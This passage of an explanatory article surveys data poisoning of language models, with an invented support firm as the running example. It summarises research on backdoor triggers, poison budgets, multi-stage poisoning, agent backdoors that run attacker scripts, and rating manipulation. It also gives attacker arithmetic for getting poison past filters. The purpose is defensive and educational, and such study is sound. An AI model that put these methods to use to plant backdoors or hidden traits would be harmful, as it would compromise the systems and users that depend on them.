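# Data poisoning through captured user data, active learning, synthetic data and distillation

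## How training data is collected and what it means to poison it

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training records so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. A training record is an example a model learns from, such as a question with its answer or a message with a label. The idea is older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes early work on spam filters in which researchers wrote spam full of words from ordinary correspondence. A filter that trained on it began to flag legitimate mail.

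Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first train a model to predict text, using a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. They then train it further on a far smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Much of that smaller set now comes from sources that outsiders can write to. An *ingestion check* is any test or rule that a developer applies to records, or to their source, before training on them.

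### Four routes into a training set

An invented firm will serve as the example throughout. It wants a small assistant to answer customers' support questions, so it trains one on 50,000 records from four sources.

| Part (invented example) | Records | Share | Who writes the prompt | Who supplies the answer or label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured conversations | 20,000 | 40% | Customers | The firm's current assistant answers, customers rate |
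| Messages selected for labelling | 5,000 | 10% | Customers | The firm's staff |
| Records from a public hub | 10,000 | 20% | Strangers | Strangers |
| Synthetic answers | 15,000 | 30% | The firm or a model | A larger model |

Fifty thousand is small by current standards but not unusual. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives 52,000 prompts for Stanford Alpaca, an early chat dataset, and more than a million for later ones such as Tülu 3.

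When a customer asks the current assistant a question and rates the answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the product logs the prompt, the response and the rating. An engineer later copies the log into the training set. These records are called *captured data*. The big chatbot companies do much the same. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as tools that collect conversations to improve their responses.

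According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out of training rates an answer, the company may still train on the entire conversation around it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement, in which the company stores the rated conversation for up to five years and detaches the feedback from the user's ID before using it. Removing the ID protects the user, but it also takes one item out of the *origin record*, the stored facts about who or what produced a training record, when, and how it entered the dataset.

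The firm has a pool of 100,000 messages that nobody has labelled yet. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgement by a model costs less than a cent. At a dollar per label, labelling the whole pool would cost $100,000, and labelling 5,000 messages would cost $5,000. So the firm uses the current model to choose which messages to label next. This is called *active learning*. An *acquisition function* gives each unlabelled message a score, often higher the less certain the model is about it, and staff label the highest-scoring messages. Customers don't choose the labels for their messages, but their wording affects whether staff see them.

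The 10,000 downloaded records come from a *hub*, a public site where people share datasets, models and small add-on weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and add-on weights are a small extra set that adjusts an existing model. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reports over 100,000 public datasets on Hugging Face, the best-known hub. The firm usually gets a file and a description from the hub, and has to trust that the description is accurate.

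The remaining 15,000 records are *synthetic data*, meaning that a model wrote them. The firm sends support questions to a larger model and stores the replies. Models can do nearly every job in making such data. Lambert lists writing new prompts from a few seed examples, rewriting old ones, answering them, judging the answers and filtering the results. Lambert thinks synthetic generation has largely replaced human writing for records that pair a prompt with an answer, because strong models write better answers than most people can at scale. The firm's assistant learns from the larger model's replies, so a fault in that model can reach the assistant without any outsider touching the firm's systems.

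### What training does with a record

*Supervised fine-tuning* gives the model a prompt and trains it to reproduce the recorded answer. Models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that really comes next in the answer gets a higher probability. For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the quantity to minimise is

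$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Engineers normally mask out the prompt, so only the answer's tokens count toward the training loss. A poisoned record therefore trains the model to write whatever the attacker put in the answer, in the context that the prompt provides.

*Preference training* uses judgements about answers. In the standard recipe, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and engineers train a separate *reward model* to give the chosen answer a higher score ($r_c$) than the rejected one ($r_r$). The reward model converts the gap in scores into a probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer, $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A gap of 2 gives about 88%. The engineers then train the assistant to write answers that score well. The firm's thumbs up and thumbs down don't come in pairs, but some methods can use single ratings,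 including Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Lambert cites. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative and may still be wrong. A dishonest rating can therefore look much like an honest difference of taste.

*Distillation* trains one model, the *student*, to imitate another, the *teacher*. Engineers who reach the teacher through a company's paid interface usually see only its text. In that case, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows, the mathematics reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's output, and this is what the firm does with its 15,000 synthetic answers. Engineers who run the teacher themselves can also read its *logits*, the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities. They can then train the student to match the teacher's whole distribution at every position, by minimising

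$$\sum_t D\big(q(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big),$$

where $q$ is the teacher's distribution over the next token, $p$ is the student's, $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are (most commonly the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Engineers often flatten both distributions first, so that the less likely tokens count for more.

Suppose that after the words "Refunds take" the teacher gives "five" a probability of 60%, "ten" 30% and "three" 10%. A text record contains only the token that the teacher produced. If the record also includes the probabilities, it contains all three tokens, and a reviewer who reads only the text will miss two of them.

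### What an attacker may want

The crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything. A simple way to do this is to flip labels, which means attaching wrong labels to otherwise normal examples. Vassilev and colleagues note that this may require altering a large percentage of the training data, and that the damage usually shows up in standard performance measures. Ordinary testing is therefore more likely to detect this kind of poisoning than any other.

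Planting a false claim or a bias slants the model's answers on only one subject, so average scores barely move. A competitor of the invented firm might want the firm's assistant to tell customers that a good product is unreliable. Fendley and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) on politically slanted answers. A *poison budget* (the number or share of records that an attacker controls) of 100 to 500 responses was enough to slant the model, and the slant spread beyond the planted examples.

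A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the *trigger*. Early triggers for language models were odd words or strings of characters, which stand out to a reader. Fendley and colleagues describe later work that used sentence structure, writing style and choice of synonyms instead. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the attacker wants the behaviour to appear reliably with the trigger, and the model to keep its normal behaviour and abilities without it. If the attacker succeeds, a test set that doesn't contain the trigger will show nothing wrong, however large it is.

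Attackers can also use poisoning to leak other people's data. The firm's captured conversations are likely to include names, addresses and order numbers, and an attacker might plant examples that train the assistant to repeat such details when given a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues list backdoor poisoning among the ways to compromise privacy in generative models.

The most unusual aim is to pass on a *hidden trait*, a preference or disposition that the student acquires from the teacher's data even though the data does not mention it. The teacher's answers might all be about delivery times, and all accurate, so that no single record is objectionable. The transfer can also happen without an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues' March 2025 index of attacks does not list it.

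### Poison with correct labels

*Clean-label poison* is a poisoned record whose label or answer looks correct to a human reviewer, so a reviewer who looks for wrong answers will miss it. The attacker may be unable to use any other kind. On the firm's selection route, outsiders write the messages but staff write the labels, so any poison that gets in will carry the label an honest employee gave it.

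Correctly labelled data can still do harm, because a model learns from every regularity in the data, including accidental ones. An attacker might send the firm many genuine refund requests, all in the same unusual sentence structure, which staff correctly label "refund". If hardly any other messages use that structure, the model may learn to treat it as a sign of a refund request, and later send a complaint written the same way to the refunds desk. Vassilev and colleagues observe that clean-label backdoors, in which the labels are correct, typically need more poisoned samples than attacks that can change labels, but rest on more realistic assumptions about what an attacker can do.

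It is hard to say exactly when a text example is still correctly labelled, because a single word such as "no" can reverse a sentence, whereas an image can change by a few pixels without anyone noticing. Researchers usually treat an attack as either clean-label or not, but Fendley and colleagues propose measuring how often a human would agree with the label. That measure seems to suit a support assistant better, since two competent employees may well disagree about whether an answer is good.

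### Measuring an attack

Suppose that 300 of the firm's 15,000 synthetic answers contain an attacker's content. The *infection rate*, the share of synthetic records with that content, is 2%. The same 300 records make up 0.6% of the full training set, so the percentage depends on which total a report divides by. After the firm trains its assistant, testers who know the trigger include it in 200 messages to the assistant. The attacker's behaviour appears in 180 of the replies, an *attack success rate* of 90%. The testers also send 1,000 messages without the trigger, and the behaviour appears in 5 of the replies, a *false trigger rate* of 0.5%.

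In general, the attack success rate is an average over $N$ test inputs,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(\text{reply}_i),$$

where $F$ gives each reply a score from 0 (the attack failed) to 1 (it succeeded). Someone has to choose $F$. For a backdoor that inserts a fixed phrase the choice is easy. For a bias it isn't, and there is no trigger either, so the testers ask about the subject in question and score how slanted each reply is. They also need a clean model for comparison: if an unpoisoned assistant already disparages the product in 20% of its replies, a poisoned one at 25% is much less alarming than the bare figure suggests.

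The false trigger rate gets less attention. Fendley and colleagues don't include it in their list of metrics. The closest metric they list is "clean performance", the model's average quality on ordinary inputs. Five bad replies in a thousand would hardly change that average, but at that rate an assistant that handles 10,000 messages a day would give about 50 bad replies daily, and customers would probably complain. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has good reason to keep the false trigger rate low.

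### Malicious files and planted instructions

Poisoning changes what a model learns. People often confuse it with two other attacks that use some of the same channels. One is malicious code in a shared model file, which runs when someone loads the file and attacks their computer, whether or not anyone goes on to train anything. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, a guide from the software-security organisation OWASP, lists this risk separately from poisoning.

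*Prompt injection* plants instructions in text that a trained model reads while it works, such as a web page or an incoming email. The attacker needs no access to the model's training data. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) places poisoning mainly at the pre-training and fine-tuning stages and prompt injection at deployment. An injected email leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the firm only has to remove it from the model's input, whereas deleting a poisoned record after training does not undo the changes it made to the weights.

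An attacker can also tamper with the training procedure and supply the finished model. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning to distinguish it from data poisoning. The firm could get such a model from a hub, or use one as the teacher that writes its synthetic answers.

When a firm trains on captured user data, hidden instructions in a user's input can lead to poisoned training examples. For example, an attacker could pose as a customer, paste in text with hidden instructions that make the firm's assistant give a harmful answer, and then click thumbs up. The product logs the exchange, so the data available for the next training run includes a harmful answer with a good rating.

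## Working out who can add records and how many they need

A *threat model* is a short written statement of who might attack a system, what they want, what they can change and what they know. For its dataset, the invented firm might write: "A competitor opens up to 50 customer accounts with us. It wants our assistant to disparage one product. It can write messages and click ratings, but it can't edit our logs and doesn't know which conversations we will train on." A colleague can then object that 50 accounts is too few, or that an employee could do more damage than a competitor.

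Threat models differ mainly in how much access the attacker has. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can add documents to the text used for *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, but who knows nothing about the model or its later training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker doesn't even know which web pages the developer will collect, but can run publicly released filters on a text before planting it. The firm should probably assume that if it screens records with open-source tools, an attacker can test records against those tools before adding them.

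What an outsider controls depends on the route.

| Route (invented example) | Records | What an outsider controls | What the firm still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages selected for labelling | 5,000 | The prompt only | The selection and the labels |
| Captured conversations | 20,000 | The prompt and the rating | The response, which its own assistant writes |
| Captured conversations with hidden instructions in pasted text | Some of the same 20,000 | The prompt, the rating and, indirectly, the response | Whether to keep the record |
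| Public hub, one contributor among many | Some of 10,000 | The prompt and the response in their own records | The choice of dataset |
| Public hub, the publisher | 10,000 | The whole file | The choice of dataset |
| Synthetic answers | 15,000 | The teacher's weights, and through them every response | The prompts, unless a model writes those too |

A customer controls only part of each record and may need many accounts to add a few hundred of them. The publisher of the hub file controls every word of 10,000 records and only needs the firm to train on the file once. The risk from either depends on how many poisoned records an attack takes.

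### The 250-document result

Researchers used to express a poison budget as a percentage. According to UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the data, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text. UK AISI tested that assumption with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues published the results in October 2025 as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

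The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

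The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this with *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, and with 250 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection.

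A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Putting many of them in the same training step made the attack less efficient, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

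The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the firm's situation. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests, and added poisoned examples that taught it to comply when the trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records, which made little difference. They also used OpenAI's paid service to plant the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned records, whether the dataset held 1,000 records or 100,000.

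For the Llama experiments they fitted a formula to the attack success rate, with $n$ records in the dataset and $b$ poisoned ones:

$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\,b}}$$

As $b$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero, and $n$ stops mattering. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives about 17 poisoned records in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so these exact numbers are less reliable than the finding that the number of poisoned records needed barely rises with dataset size.

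The number of poisoned records needed does depend on how the developer trains. When the researchers cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate (the size of each update) to a sixteenth, the number needed to push the attack's success rate past 80% rose from 20 to 90. Poison also worked best when spread evenly through fine-tuning. If it all came at the start, enough clean data afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

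The study has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It stops at 13 billion parameters, and its backdoors are simple. Anthropic points out that earlier researchers had more trouble planting complex behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code. The study also doesn't show a backdoor surviving the full training of a commercial assistant. In a simulation of that later training, about 100 corrective examples brought the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo below a 30% success rate. But those examples targeted the planted behaviour directly, by teaching the model to answer German questions in English. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't write examples that specific.

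### What a fixed count means for the firm

For the invented firm, 250 records are 0.5% of the 50,000 total. They would be 1.25% of the captured conversations, 1.7% of the synthetic answers, 2.5% of the hub records or 5% of the labelled messages, so any of the four sources could supply them. The figure of 250 comes from pretraining, where the documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The fine-tuning results suggest that fewer than 100 short records might be enough, so the firm would be unwise to treat 250 as a safe limit.

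The firm can't defend itself by collecting more clean data, because an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned records rather than a fixed share of the dataset. Doubling the dataset to 100,000 records halves the attacker's share to 0.25% but leaves the attack about as strong. It also gives outsiders twice as many opportunities to add poisoned records.

Screening also gets harder. If an attacker submits 1,000 poisoned records and needs 250 to get through, a filter that catches more than 75% of them stops the attack. If the attacker submits 5,000 and still needs 250, the filter has to catch more than 95%. If only 50 of the 5,000 need to get through, it has to catch more than 99%. In practice, the attacker's main difficulty is often getting any records accepted. Anthropic makes this point about the web, noting that someone who could guarantee that one poisoned page would enter the training data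 could make that page longer.

### Attacks that depend on the share

Not every attack works like this. Making a model worse at everything seems to depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase $\Delta$ followed a power law in the poisoned share $\varepsilon$:

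$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

Simple theory predicts $a = 2$. A small amount of poison moves the model's weights by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. Near the bottom of a smooth valley, the loss rises with the square of that distance, so halving the poisoned share should cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare examples, which account for much of what a model learns, break the smoothness that the simple theory assumes. With either the predicted or the measured exponents, adding clean data reduces this kind of damage.

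The harm from ordinary mistakes in fine-tuning data also seems to depend on the share of records that are wrong. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on data with varying proportions of incorrect answers. Performance and safety had already dropped sharply at 10% incorrect, and the paper puts the danger range at 10% to 25%. For the firm, that would mean 5,000 to 12,500 incorrect records.

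The success of some targeted attacks also depends on the poisoned share of the data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that 2,000 poisoned records in 5,000 were as potent as 4,000 in 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. An attack that needed 40% of the firm's data would need 20,000 records, as many as the firm's largest source supplies. Neither the hub publisher, with 10,000 records, nor the teacher's supplier, with 15,000, could reach that number alone. But the share is measured within one training run, so if the firm trained on the synthetic answers first and added the rest later, the teacher's supplier would control every answer in the first run.

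So it is reasonable to assume at first that an attacker needs a fixed number of records for a simple backdoor and a share of the dataset for general damage. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes a case that fits neither. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German, for users with a particular first name. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for other users, the new model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained that name, and never otherwise. In a dataset fixed at 30,000 records, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the records were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

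Their explanation is a small regression. Suppose the model predicts the trait from two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name):

$$\text{trait} = u \cdot \text{task} + v \cdot \text{trigger}.$$

The poisoned records always contain both the task and the trigger name, so the data fix only the sum $u + v$ of the task's weight $u$ and the name's weight $v$. Training tends to link the trait to the task, and the name then has no effect on an ordinary question about something else. The clean records contain the task without the trigger or the trait, which pushes $u$ to zero, so $v$ has to account for the trait in the poisoned records.

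The effect also occurs outside number lists. After training with 500 mislabelled, marked examples, a small classifier of handwritten digits labelled 9.8% of marked test digits as "7". Adding 9,000 correct, unmarked examples raised that to 60.5%. The clean data has to resemble the poison in task and format, and the effect doesn't occur below some minimum number of poisoned records. Testing a suspicious source by training a small model on it alone can therefore miss the poison. The firm could test its hub file this way, see nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing in its own clean support questions.

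### How much planted text gets through

Attackers have to submit more records than they need, because many never reach training. Graf and colleagues estimated how many, in July 2026, for comments planted on ordinary websites. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{comment captured}) \times P(\text{page survives filters}).$$

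They looked for comment systems on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found them on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments with planted text in their own copies of the pages. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Rules on length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8% of the remaining pages, language filters passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left, so about 5.5% passed all three steps. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives a probability of about 0.13% that a page has a comment system and that a comment planted there survives extraction and filtering.

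At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages to allow for lower odds. Only 3.4% of the 190,000 pages have comments, so the attacker would post roughly 6,300 comments, which is feasible with automated tools.

The true number could be higher or lower. Some sites block bots in ways that a saved copy of the page doesn't reveal, and the researchers posted nothing on live sites. They tested one set of filters, but other developers use different ones. The route also matters a great deal, because adverts let outsiders put text on other people's pages too, but the text extraction never picked up their content. If the developer has a model rewrite the pages, as some now do, about two thirds of planted claims survive, but gibberish doesn't.

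The firm can do the same sum for its own routes. Say it keeps 30% of conversations for training, and its filters miss 20% of an attacker's. Then 6% get through, and an attacker who wants 250 records in the dataset needs about 4,200 conversations. (Both rates are invented, but the firm could measure real ones by planting harmless marked records and counting how many come out at the other end.)

### Poison across several training stages

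The firm starts from a model that someone else pretrained, so planted web text can reach its assistant without passing through any of its four routes. Researchers disagree about whether the poison survives later training. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens came from planted comments favouring one company over a rival. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred that company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data reduced the gap to 2.6 points, and the larger models kept a smaller share of the bias than the smaller ones.

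Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite in October 2026. They built *agents*, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text so that a trigger would make the agent download and run an attacker's script. All the later training was clean. With an ordinary-looking trigger that could turn up in a user's own request, the attack worked on 92.7% of test prompts for a model with 4 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. These rates are high partly because each prompt got 32 attempts and one success was enough. Even so, the poisoned agents never ran the command on a standard set of clean requests, and they did as well as unpoisoned ones on tests of ability.

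The two results may be compatible. Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model plenty of practice at answering questions, which could remove a general bias but may never affect a rule about one rare situation. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in plain prose worked far better than imitation transcripts (92.7% against 3.2%), so a filter that looks for suspicious transcripts would miss the more dangerous version.

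The agent experiments also suggest that 250 documents won't be enough to produce every behaviour. With a rarer trigger, Hu and colleagues cut the poison from 0.1% of the text to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, and the success rate fell from 20% to 1.4% in single training runs. Those 2,500 documents were ten times the number that was enough to produce gibberish. The dataset stayed the same size throughout, so the experiment can't show whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the text.

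Attackers can also poison more than one stage of training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals was enough to create a backdoor that succeeded over 90% of the time. They then trained the models on preference data, using either *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of answers, or *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which uses a separate reward model.

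Clean preference training of either kind reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. But the backdoor was still dormant in the model, and a small amount of poisoned preference data revived it. The following results are for DPO on a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
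| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Half a percent of the refusals is about 22 records. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the 0.5% and 1% are shares of different datasets and can't be added to make 1.5%. The PPO result is more striking. Poisoning either 5% of the preference pairs or the fine-tuning data achieved almost nothing alone, but doing both worked on the larger models, though not on the smallest.

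Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", in which each attack looks harmless when tested alone. At the firm, one team might check the hub file and another the customer ratings, and each could reasonably report that its data is safe. Neither team would know if the same person had published the file and opened customer accounts. Unconnected attackers seem to help each other less. When the researchers gave the two stages different triggers, each trigger had its own effect, and the later stage's poison dominated when both were present.

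### Public attempts

People have begun to try this openly. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data where AI companies' crawlers will find them. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the data is code with logic errors and other bugs, and that a source inside the project said its members work for major US AI companies. The project's stated aim is to damage AI systems, which it regards as a threat to humanity.

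Landymore notes that nobody yet knew how many sites would take part, or whether companies could easily filter the material out. The plan is also doubtful because buggy code without a trigger is meant to cause general damage, which appears to depend on the share of poisoned data. A few hundred pages would do very little to a model trained on trillions of tokens.

AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit community with 46,000 followers that posts false stories for AI systems to pick up. In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an AI summary that falsely claimed President Trump had died of rabies, which the article presents as a success for the group. This probably wasn't data poisoning, because a search summary draws on pages the system has just looked up, and the error seems to have been corrected since. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken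 no action against the community because its posts were clearly satire.

No one has shown that either campaign changed what a model learned in training. But the campaigns show that some people are willing to try, so a threat model that includes only competitors and criminals is too narrow.

### The origin record

The firm can't tell how many records one person contributed unless it stored that information when the records arrived. An origin record needs the following fields for this purpose.

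| Field | What it holds | What the firm can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Record ID | A number for the record, with a hash (a short fingerprint of the text) | Notice later edits |
| Parent IDs | The records from which a person or model made this one | Trace rewrites and copies to their source |
| Contributor code | A stable code for the customer, employee, publisher or model | Count records per contributor |
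| Account links | Sign-up date, organisation, shared payment details | Treat several accounts as one party |
| Writers | Who wrote the prompt, the response, and the label or rating | See what the contributor controlled |
| Model version | The exact model behind any generated text | Find every answer from a bad teacher |
| Times | When someone wrote the record and when it entered the dataset | Spot sudden bursts |
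| Checks | Which ingestion checks ran, and their results | Repeat a check that proves weak |
| Use | The training runs and stages that included the record | Add up a contributor's records across stages |

A random contributor code that doesn't identify the customer is enough for counting, provided that the same customer always gets the same code. If the firm strips the customer ID from its ratings and doesn't replace it, 250 ratings from one account look the same as 250 from different customers.

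Parent IDs matter because a pipeline can turn one record into several. *Rapid Poison* (2026) examines a defence that expands examples of known attacks into synthetic training data. The defence generates 1,000 samples from 300 reference examples, using each reference three or four times. An attacker who poisons 18 references can therefore produce 54 to 72 poisoned training samples. Without parent IDs, those samples all appear to come from the firm's own generator.

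With these fields the firm can put a ceiling on what one party can add. Let $k$ be the most records that it accepts from one account, $m$ the number of accounts that an attacker can run without the firm linking them, and $f$ the largest number of training records that it makes from one original. The attacker's budget is then at most

$$m \times k \times f.$$

If the firm accepts 5 records per account and makes no copies, an attacker needs 50 accounts to reach 250 records. If the firm turns each record into 4, the attacker needs only 13. For an attack that needs 50 records, 10 accounts are enough without copies, or 3 with them. The firm can lower $k$, but it would lose data from its busiest honest customers. Raising the cost of an account, for example by accepting records only from customers who have bought something, may be the better option.

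The ceiling on records per contributor must cover all stages together, because of the results on sequential poisoning. It also works only where many people each contribute a little. The hub file comes from one publisher and the synthetic answers come from one teacher model, and together they make up 25,000 of the 50,000 records. Any ceiling low enough to be useful would exclude both sources, so the firm has to decide whether it trusts the suppliers of half its data.

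## Taking in user conversations and ratings

The invented firm's largest source is the 20,000 conversations it captures from customers. Customers choose the prompts and the ratings, and experiments suggest that this is enough to change a model's answers. The source can still look safer than a file from a stranger, because each customer supplies only a few conversations and the firm's own assistant writes every response.

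### How a conversation becomes a record

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes how ChatGPT collected ratings in 2023. A user could rate a single answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down and add a comment. A user who requested a second answer was also prompted to say whether it was better than the first, worse or the same. OpenAI used feedback on false answers, together with other comparisons, to train reward models for GPT-4.

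*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail a company's pipeline for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The pipeline first removes conversations that fail privacy and safety filters. It then converts each prompt to an *embedding*, a list of numbers that puts similar texts close together, and thins out near-duplicates. Further rules adjust the mix, for example by limiting any one character to 3% of the conversations.

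For part of the training set, Meta's models write several new answers to each remaining prompt. A reward model scores them, and Meta keeps the best one if its score is above a threshold. This part of the training set therefore contains users' prompts but not the answers they saw. Meta also trained small models to predict whether a user would click thumbs up or keep chatting, and used those predictions to help select records. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so they relied mainly on trained annotators' judgements.

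The firm uses a simpler method, training directly on the logged prompt, response and rating, which gives a dishonest customer more influence than a Meta user has.

### Rewarding an answer the model gives only sometimes

A customer can't write the assistant's response, but can write a prompt that makes the assistant choose between an ordinary answer and an unwanted one. The customer then clicks thumbs up only when the unwanted answer appears. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested this attack, mostly with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method that learns from single ratings. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a rating $f$ of $+1$ or $-1$, KTO minimises the average of

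$$1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r(x,y) - z_0(x)\,]\big), \qquad r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from before training. The quantity $r$ measures how much more likely training has made the response, $z_0$ measures how far the model has drifted from the frozen copy on that prompt, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training lowers the loss by making the response more likely after a thumbs up and less likely after a thumbs down.

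The gradient shows how hard one rating pushes. Treating $z_0$ as fixed and writing $u$ for $f\beta(r - z_0)$, it is

$$-f\beta\,\sigma(u)\,(1-\sigma(u))\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

When training starts, $r$ and $z_0$ are zero for every response, so the middle factor is always a quarter and any difference comes from the last factor. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the model picks between just two answers and gives the unwanted one with probability $p$. A thumbs up on that answer then pushes the model towards it in proportion to $1-p$. If the model already gives the answer 99% of the time, there is almost nothing left to learn. If it gives the answer 1% of the time, each thumbs up has nearly full force, but the attacker gets to click only once in a hundred attempts. The average push per attempt is proportional to

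$$p\,(1-p),$$

which is largest when $p$ is one half. At 1% or 99% it is about 25 times smaller.

When Hillel and colleagues asked models to choose randomly between two answers, GPT-5 gave the unwanted one 43% of the time and Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, gave it 47% of the time. Zephyr-7B, another small open model, included it in 68% of its responses. A model that follows instructions well will probably be easier to steer towards giving the unwanted answer half the time.

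So far the model has learned to prefer the unwanted answer only after a contrived prompt. The attacker needs the preference to carry over to ordinary questions, so the contrived prompt has to resemble them. A stronger version of the attack includes the ordinary question in the prompt.

### What the attack achieved

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on 200 poisoned records and 1,800 records from a public feedback dataset. They tried to plant claims about an invented animal, false financial news, and a habit of writing code that switches off a website's security check. In the main test, the model chose between a planted answer and a sound one.

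| Planted content | How often the model gave the planted answer | Score on a short general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Rose from 5% to 51% | Stayed around 60% |
| Invented animal, with the ordinary question in the prompt | Rose from 5% to 65% | Stayed around 60% |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | Rose by about 2 points |
| Insecure code | 53% of two-way choices, 60% of open-ended tasks | Stayed around 70% |

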